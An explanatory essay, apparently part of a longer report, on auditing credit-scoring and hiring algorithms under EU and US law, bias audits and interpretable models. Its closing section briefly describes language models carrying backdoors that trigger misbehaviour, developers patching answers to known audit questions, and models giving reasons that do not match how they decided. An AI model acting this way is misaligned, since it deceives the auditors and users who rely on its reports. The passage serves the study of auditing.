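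Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for an explanation whenever a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a human makes the final decision. Article 86 is therefore likely to matter more to job applicants and students than to loan applicants.

### An assessment that most providers carry out themselves

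The AI Act's main form of audit is the *conformity assessment*, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency to deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. The provider must complete the assessment before putting the system on the market.

Annex III has eight categories. For seven of them, including credit and hiring, the provider uses a procedure called internal control, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. This procedure does not involve a *notified body*, which is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need a notified body, and their providers can still choose internal control if they fully apply harmonised standards.

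Internal control has three steps, and the lender would take all of them itself:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the scoring model meets them too.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the model, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.

The lender then signs a declaration that the model conforms and must keep the documentation in case the authorities ask for it. Researchers call this a first-party audit, although the Act attaches legal consequences to it.

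AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's law, which may involve an outside assessor. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Omnibus clarified that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

As deployers, lenders will also have to assess a credit-scoring system's likely effects on people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and notify the authority of the results. The Omnibus lets them reuse parts of any impact assessment they have already written under the GDPR. The Act gives the applicant no right to read either assessment.

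A conformity assessment under the Act tests a system against one section of the chapter on high-risk systems. That section includes Article 13, so the assessment should cover what the provider tells the deployer. It doesn't cover the explanations owed to affected people under Article 86, which is in a different chapter, among the remedies. A provider could therefore assess a credit model correctly, and a bank that bought the model could still send refused applicants misleading explanations.

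### Whether the Omnibus postponed Article 86

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in products. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late standards and the need for more guidance. Article 86 may not share the December 2027 start date that many commentators give for the high-risk rules, because the legal text is more specific than their summaries.

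The version of the Omnibus on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of law, postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Section 4 of Chapter IX, so the Omnibus did not postpone it. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, which a recital in the Omnibus confirms.

Almost nobody can use Article 86 yet, however, because it concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk, Article 6, is in one of the postponed sections. Governments asked the Commission about this consequence while they were negotiating the law, and the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025) contains the Commission's answers. The Commission said that duties such as Article 86 might already apply but would "not yet have practical effect", because no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. This answer was about a draft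 with a more flexible timetable, but the final law postpones the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.

A refused applicant could object that Annex III lists credit scoring and that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III. The objection looks weak because Article 86 requires a system to be high-risk as well as listed, and Article 6 exempts some listed systems from the high-risk category. But only a court could settle the matter, and the Commission's answers don't bind a court.

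| Duty | Who owes it | Who benefits | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Whoever makes the automated decision, including some scoring agencies | The affected person | 25 May 2018 |
| Information under Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
| Conformity assessment | Provider | Authorities, which can ask for the documents | In practice, the same dates as Article 13 |
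| Explanation under Article 86 | Deployer | The affected person | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice 2 December 2027 |

Conformity assessment is in much the same position as Article 86. The Omnibus postponed the provider's duty to follow the procedure, but not the section that describes it.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a high-risk system is on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. "Operators" includes deployers, so the exemption appears to cover Article 86 as well. A lender that launches its model in November 2027 and doesn't change the design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. Lenders do retrain their models, however, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended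 for public authorities have a fixed compliance deadline of 2 August 2030, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to build into their procurement and contracts.

The regulators aren't ready either. Member states should have named their supervisory authorities by August 2025. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had definitively notified the Commission of a contact point, and three other countries had done so provisionally. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026, when the Omnibus brought forward the provision that allows them.

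The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, powers to order a company to provide access to its AI system and explanations relating to it, to appoint independent auditors to help, and to fine a company that supplies misleading information. An auditor with these powers could compare the explanations directly with the system. But the powers cover only systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines, so they would not apply to the lender with the four scores.

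### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending, has required lenders to give reasons for refusing an application. The lender must send an *adverse-action notice*, normally within 30 days, that either states the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. This duty applies whether a person, a computer or both made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the law, a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

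The lender must give its real reasons, but they can be very short. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The lender in the example could write "income" and "place of residence". The applicant would then learn that her postcode mattered, which the European counterfactual might leave out, but not how much income she would have needed.

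The commentary also accepts more than one method of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with people who only just passed. In the example, these people scored 40 and have low incomes, as she does, but live in postcode 1. Only the postcode separates her from them, so it becomes the main reason. Alternatively, the lender may compare her with all applicants. If the four types of applicant are equally common, low-income applicants score 40 points less on average than high-income applicants, while the average gap between the postcodes is 30 points. Income then becomes the main reason, so the choice of comparison affects the explanation, as it does with SHAP.

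In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that administers Regulation B, told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even if their models were so complex that those reasons were hard to identify. The European Court of Justice reached much the same conclusion in 2025. The CFPB also took a step towards auditing the explanations, reporting in its *Supervisory Highlights* of January 2025 that examiners had directed credit-card lenders to test and validate the methods they used to pick the reasons in their notices. The AI Act's conformity assessment does not include this check.

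American lenders still had to state reasons for their decisions in 2026. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed narrowing Regulation B so that it would no longer cover practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. The proposal left the rules on notices unchanged. The duty to state reasons is in the statute itself, so only Congress can remove it. Checking is more fragile because it depends on how many examiners the agency sends out, and in April 2025 the CFPB's leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations.

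## The case for testing outcomes instead of asking for reasons

*Outcome testing* judges a system by its outputs across groups or matched cases, without using explanations of its decisions. Its supporters think audits should rely on facts that don't depend on the choice of explanation method. One such fact is the number of people a lender refuses, which stays the same even though a different method might change the reasons in the refusal notices.

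The case for testing outcomes is strong because a refusal does the same harm to the applicant whatever the reason for it, and because a lender can reword an explanation much more easily than it can hide how many people it turned away. The same test works on a scoring table, a neural network or a loan officer, which is why civil-rights groups could audit landlords and employers long before there were models to explain. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that an AI audit probes a system and measures its outputs to infer how it works and what social impact it has, "without direct access to the internals".

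### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

The simplest outcome test compares groups. Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two ethnic groups of equal size, A and B. In both postcodes, half of each group has a low income. The groups differ only in where they live, with 80% of group A but 20% of group B in postcode 0. The lender still refuses only low-income applicants who live in postcode 0.

| Per 100 applicants | Group A | Group B |
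| --- | --- | --- |
| Low income, postcode 0 (refused) | 40 | 10 |
| Low income, postcode 1 | 10 | 40 |
| High income, postcode 0 | 40 | 10 |
| High income, postcode 1 | 10 | 40 |
| **Approved** | **60** | **90** |

The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. For group A it is 60% ÷ 90%, or 0.67. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

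The lender's letters told the refused applicants that their incomes were too low. That was true, but the two groups have the same incomes, so income alone can't produce a gap of 30 percentage points. An auditor with a list of decisions, incomes and ethnic groups would know that something else was at work, and she wouldn't need an explanation to find out. (Researchers have run experiments on how much more access a fairness audit needs.)

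The other main method is matched-pair testing, in which the auditor submits two applications that differ in one respect. Housing testers and the researchers who sent out résumés worked this way. An auditor could likewise resubmit the lender's refused application with only the postcode changed, and any change in the score would have to come from the postcode. One pair is enough for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Researchers testing employers need many pairs because employers are less consistent.

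A matched pair can also miss the problem. If the auditor changed only the applicant's ethnic group, the score would stay the same because ethnic group isn't an input to the model. She would find no discrimination at a lender that approves 90% of one group and 60% of the other. To find the problem with pairs, she has to suspect the postcode first. Comparing approval rates by group reveals the gap without that suspicion but doesn't identify its cause, so an auditor would do well to use both methods.

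### Reliability without reasons

Some philosophers argue more broadly that a good enough track record can justify using a system nobody can explain. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) critically reviews several versions of this argument.

One version of the argument, by London, draws on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Theories have sometimes made doctors confident in treatments that later proved dangerous. London concludes that people should choose algorithms as doctors should choose treatments, by testing whether they work.

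Buijsman objects to comparing a diagnostic model to a drug, because the model does the doctor's job. A doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still say why she prescribed it, for instance that it helped patients with similar symptoms, and a colleague can challenge that reason. Buijsman admits that this doesn't settle the matter, since people may trust doctors more for their record than for their reasons.

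Durán and Jongsma start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not the believer can say why. They also argue against explanation tools. A tool might draw a simple decision tree to represent the black box, but the user then needs a reason to believe that the tree matches the model. If she gets that reason from a second tool, the same doubt arises about that tool, and so on without end.

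Buijsman replies that the regress stops early for some tools. He agrees that it is hard to know whether a linear approximation matches a model, but argues that a counterfactual explanation correctly identifies a change that alters the output. At the lender, an auditor could confirm the statement about income by resubmitting the application with a high income and seeing a score of 50. The reply works, but it also supports the case for testing outcomes, because the auditor used an outcome test to check the explanation.

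Robbins also objects that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that person could program those considerations and do without machine learning. Buijsman thinks this is plainly wrong, because people can often judge a decision without being able to write down rules for making it. Most people can recognise a cat without being able to define one. Similarly, a regulator may be sure that postcodes shouldn't count against anyone without knowing how to predict who will repay a loan.

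The reliability argument is most convincing when testers can measure the result that people care about, as in a drug trial, where they can count the patients who recover. A lender, however, learns whether the people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused, who have the most reason to complain, would have repaid theirs.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has required some employers to test outcomes. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. Under the department's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

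Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules, an employer may use a tool to score candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. This notice is the closest the law comes to requiring an explanation, and candidates receive it before the tool has scored them.

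The auditor can't work for the employer or the software vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can hire and pay the auditor, so these are second-party audits in the usual terminology.

The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The rules include an invented example, and these are some of its figures (the last three groups exclude Hispanic applicants):

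| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate, but it selects Black men about a fifth less often than white men. The lowest ratio, 0.789, is for a group of only 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one. The calculation also omits 250 applicants because their sex or ethnicity was unknown.

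For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the proportion of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which can change the result substantially. Suppose an employer used the lender's four scores to screen candidates, with the same two groups. Half the candidates score 20 or 40 and half score 50 or 90, so the median is 45. Everyone with a high income scores above it, and they make up half of each group. The impact ratio is therefore a perfect 1.00, whereas the same model had a ratio of 0.67 when the auditor counted approvals. The ratios differ because the official test uses a cutoff of 45 and the employer's cutoff is 35.

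In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of real audits, whose measures often don't match how employers use the tools. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. So measurements of outcomes depend on human choices too, but outsiders can at least criticise those choices if the employer publishes them.

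Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating that law. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* lists the lack of an audit, a published summary or the required notices as grounds for the public to report an employer, but it does not list a biased result.

### How many employers published an audit

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for evidence of compliance. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

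These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its recruiters give something else more weight than the tool's output, or might have commissioned an audit and kept the results to itself. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, which the study calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

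The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio. It could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law, whereas *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year.

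Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with nine out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted in the 53% if even one is low. The sample was also larger and covered another year.

Missing data was a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are of unknown group. If all of the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie in this range:

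$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose a lender approved 60 of 100 applicants known to be in group A, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. Group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. If group B's rate is 90%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.44 or as high as 0.81, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule.

If all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to one group, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though Gerchick and colleagues think this unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in a method whose main attraction is that it relies on facts.

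Employers that lack enough real data can use "test data", as 16% of the audit reports did. Some auditors produced candidates' scores with a random number generator, so their impact ratios reflect the generator's output rather than real candidates' scores.

### Weak enforcement, with signs of change

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit that judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

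Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. Their firm, DCI, sells such audits. One test caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about.

The city agreed to adopt ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and stronger reviews of audits. It declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate all those the comptroller had found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because most of the test complaints never reached the department.

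The department has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These signs are promising, but none is a penalty under Local Law 144, and in 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under that law.

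Federal law was supposed to give the published figures some force. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 restricts hiring practices that have an unjustified *disparate impact*, meaning they disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency that enforces this protection, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking it. Burrows thinks the law sets the right test for any screening tool: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An impact ratio can't show whether a tool passes that test.

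### A model that predicted the wrong thing accurately

In the best-known example of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future care costs, which the health systems treated as a measure of medical need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that this went wrong because the health-care system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

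Suppose a white patient and a Black patient are equally ill, but care will cost $8,000 for the white patient and $5,000 for the Black patient. A model that ranks patients by predicted cost would put the Black patient lower on the list for help, even if it predicted both costs exactly. An auditor who compared the predictions with the actual costs would find the model equally accurate for both patients. A reliabilist could say that the hospital's beliefs about cost were justified but its beliefs about need were not, because nobody had shown that the process was reliable for need.

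Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity with an outcome test. They compared how sick Black and white patients with the same score were, which didn't require an explanation of any individual score. Comparing selection rates alone would have been less informative, since a low rate for Black patients could in principle have meant that they were healthier.

The test detected the fault because the researchers compared the scores with illness instead of cost. To choose that comparison, an auditor has to know what the model predicts, or at least doubt that it predicts need, and she must also have medical records. Because the researchers knew what the model predicted, they could also explain the disparity and identify the remedy, which was to predict something closer to need.

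Supporters of outcome testing can accept this and still object to explanations of individual decisions. Their auditors would also have to check what the model predicts and whether that is the right thing to predict. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to identify who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why any stand-in, such as cost, represents the real goal.

An auditor would usually look for these answers in design documents or ask the people who commissioned the model. Even if she had the lender's whole scoring table and compared every approval rate, she might still not know whether a score of 90 means an applicant is likely to repay or likely to pay a lot in late fees.

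## The case for using only models that people can read

An auditor who has the lender's scoring table at least knows exactly how the lender calculates its scores. Supporters of interpretable models think auditors should always know this about models used for important decisions. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the fullest case for using such models instead of explaining black boxes.

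### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would equal the model, so nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and an applicant who is refused a loan can't tell whether hers is one of them, especially if the lender chose the explanation.

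An explanation can also match the outputs and get the cause wrong. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the American data she has used. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the first model uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, the reoffending score it investigated, by fitting a linear model that included race. (The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's comparison of error rates, which was an outcome test.)

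The argument proves less than it seems to, because an explanation can be wrong in ways that don't matter, like the straight line that gets the lender's scores slightly wrong but every decision right. The argument also doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation, which makes one claim about one case and can be entirely true. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because a judge or loan officer often knows something that isn't in the database, and a counterfactual doesn't help her work out how much that knowledge should change the result.

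### Rule lists, curves and points

Rudin gives no single definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. For tabular data she favours short models, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements. One that Rudin describes predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one.

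An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

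An auditor can plot the curve for age and see how the score changes as applicants get older. The best-known modern model of this kind is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the EBM's explanations of individual predictions are exact, because each prediction is a sum of the inputs' contributions.

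A basic GAM couldn't reproduce the lender's four scores, because a high income adds 50 points in postcode 1 but 30 in the other postcode. It would need an extra term that gives high-income applicants in postcode 1 another 20 points. EBMs can include such terms for pairs of inputs.

*Scoring systems* add and subtract whole points. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand, and algorithms can now find the points from data.

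### Reading a scorecard

Suppose a second lender uses this invented scorecard and approves anyone with at least 2 points:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Earns over £30,000 | +2 |
| Has had the same job for two years | +1 |
| Has had the same address for three years | +1 |
| Owes more than half a year's income | −1 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | −3 |

One applicant earns £35,000, has had her job for five years, moved house last year, owes little and missed one payment. She scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, and the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment she would have scored 3, so a good counterfactual explanation would mention it.

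An auditor can also use the scorecard to work out which applicants the lender will always refuse. An applicant can earn at most 4 points from the first three lines, and a missed payment reduces that to 1, so the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment. An applicant who earns £30,000 or less can pass only with a steady job, a steady address and neither of the penalties. So a low earner who moved to the country last year can't get a loan, even if she has never owed anyone money.

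The auditor can find both rules by adding up points, without running the model. Her check covers all 32 possible types of applicant, eight of which pass. With a black box, she would have to think to test recent arrivals or happen to notice a pattern in the refusals.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age and income. She suggests that when data is limited, many different models usually predict almost equally well, and the larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. She presents this as a theory about why accurate simple models might exist, so it can't replace measuring a simple model's accuracy.

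Comparisons up to 2024 mostly supported her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven GAMs against seven common models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found neither kind of model consistently better. But many of the neural networks were tiny, with a median of 21 parameters where papers gave enough detail to work out the size.

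Black boxes have improved a lot since then. The strongest are now tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes one with an Elo rating of 1,866 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. CatBoost, a leading black box of the older kind, has a rating of 1,394. *TabArena* (2025) explains that a gap of 400 points means the stronger model should win ten times out of eleven, so this gap of 472 implies a win rate of about 94%.

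However, a model can win often by tiny margins. TabArena also measures *improvability*, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the gap between the model's error and the best method's error on a dataset, as a percentage of the model's error. *TabAbax* (2026) reports average improvability for 41 methods on the 142 datasets of another benchmark, BeyondArena. The last column converts three of these averages into error rates for a dataset where the best method's error is 10.

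| Method | Kind | Improvability | Error if the best is 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 7.8% | 10.8 |
| CatBoost (tuned) | Older black box | 17.2% | 12.1 |
| Linear model (tuned) | Readable | 30.1% | 14.3 |

This is a substantial loss for the linear model, but linear models aren't the best readable models, and the 41 methods include no GAM. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs did best overall, beating linear models clearly at predicting quantities and slightly at sorting cases into two classes. The study included no black boxes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap EBMs would close.

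The average also hides large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), which uses a scale where 1 is perfect, logistic regression scored 0.701 on one dataset against 0.716 for XGBoost, a popular black box. On another it scored 0.476 against 0.942. (Logistic regression is a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes.)

Some researchers are trying to make the new black boxes easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version that predicts by taking a weighted average of past cases. It came within 0.12 percentage points of a comparable black box on 55 datasets. An auditor could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal. But the model is still much less readable than a scorecard, because a neural network determines which borrowers are similar.

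Rudin rightly objects that benchmarks keep the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Reading the models led her team to correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. A benchmark can't measure this benefit, but a team with a black box can also clean its data, perhaps by using a readable model to find problems. The recent results make it hard to maintain that readable models generally lose no accuracy. The loss could still be small in many cases, but someone has to measure it in each one.

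### What lenders would give up

Rudin's best evidence from lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black-box model that predicted default and then explain how the model worked. One team instead won a prize with an additive model that needed no separate explanation. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

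Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found a gap between logistic regression and XGBoost on other lending data, a standard dataset of credit-card customers in Taiwan. Given one customer who defaulted and one who didn't, logistic regression ranked the defaulter as riskier about 72% of the time, and XGBoost about 78%. An earlier benchmark of 41 methods, which they cite, found gains of three to five points for models that combine many smaller ones. Neither comparison shows how a modern GAM would have done on the Taiwanese data.

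Kanziga and colleagues propose a compromise, a readable scorecard with a black box that corrects its errors. The hybrid matched XGBoost on the Taiwanese data, but the scorecard supplied at least 90% of the prediction for only about 6% of customers. They also used the hybrid to predict who had a bank account in survey data from four East African countries. People with no more than primary education were 32 percentage points more likely than those with more schooling to have the black box supply over 30% of their prediction, and rural people were 18 points more likely than urban people. A lender using such a hybrid could end up giving clearer reasons to its more educated customers.

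Few lenders would voluntarily accept a large loss of accuracy. The 20 finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) required any system to be accurate and legally compliant before they would consider how easy it was to understand. Companies can also charge for a secret formula more easily than for three rules that anyone could copy.

Rudin therefore proposes regulation, in a strong and a weak version. Under the strong version, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weak version, an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. (Economists have modelled what restricting lenders to simple models would cost.)

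The weak version fits the evidence better. The strong version would have no effect on the Taiwanese data if logistic regression were the only alternative, because XGBoost is more accurate. The weak version would require the lender to try a GAM and disclose any remaining gap in accuracy, and an auditor could repeat the comparison. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly recommends that developers start with a simple model and measure what they gain by making it more complex.

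### Readable and still unfair

A readable model can still discriminate. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a scoring system for predicting who would break parole, and it counted being a "recent immigrant" against people. The invented scorecard's line about addresses could have a similar effect without mentioning immigrants. The first lender's table disadvantaged one ethnic group through its use of postcodes. An auditor could see from the table that postcodes matter, but would need data about the applicants to learn who lives where.

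Rudin replies that bias is easier to detect and debate in a model people can read. They can see what the model leaves out as well as what it uses. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would notice if they could see the formula. Her reply supports reading models in addition to testing outcomes, since an auditor can use the scorecard to decide which groups to compare, and the comparison to measure how much harm the rule does.

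Models also become harder to read as they grow. A patient auditor could study the 30 curves of a GAM with 30 inputs, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by complicated interactions. Adding interaction terms recovers some of the accuracy but makes the model harder to follow, and 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels because deeper trees would typically have had hundreds or thousands of branching points and endpoints.

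Rudin answers that a large model made of rules can still give each person a short explanation, because only a few of the rules apply to that person. That would satisfy a refused applicant, but an auditor has to understand all the rules. A better answer is to search harder for a small model. The search can be slow. In the study by Billa and colleagues, one method that looks for the smallest accurate tree took about 100 times as long as the standard method. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin considers a slow search less of a problem than a flawed model.

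### Where no readable model exists

All these models need inputs that mean something to a person. *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) argues that representing a model as a simple function of meaningful attributes can be trivial, difficult or impossible, depending on the application. Income is already meaningful, but someone would first have to translate an email stored as a string of zeros and ones into attributes such as the sender's domain.

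For images, Rudin describes neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, such as a typical head or wing. They were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Nobody has found anything comparable for tasks that large language models do, such as answering a customer's letter or summarising a medical file. A scorecard can't write a reply or a summary, so an auditor can't demand one in place of a language model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin wrote with colleagues, asks for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions only "if possible".

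The case for readable models is strongest for decisions such as lending and bail, where the stakes are high, the useful facts are few and meaningful, and measured comparisons show that readable models lose little accuracy. Even in these cases, a language model may supply some of the facts. Suppose the second lender uses one to read bank statements and report whether the applicant missed a payment. The auditor could read the whole scorecard and see that a missed payment always leads to refusal, but she would have to check the language model's reports against the statements to find out how often it wrongly reports one.

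## The case for letting auditors look inside the model

Nobody can read a language model like a scorecard, but an auditor may still be able to inspect it. Some researchers want auditors to work out their own explanations from a model's internals, so they don't have to accept the developer's or rely on outputs alone. The internals include the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its *activations*, the numbers it calculates as it processes a particular input.

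Casper and colleagues made this case in January 2024. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced models could do little more than send queries and read the answers.

### What queries can miss

A chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes rare failures easy to miss. A model with a backdoor misbehaves only when a trigger appears in the input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. When an auditor does find a fault, she learns little about its cause by querying the model. Methods such as LIME can misidentify which parts of the input mattered, and language models often justify their decisions with reasons that don't match how they reached them.

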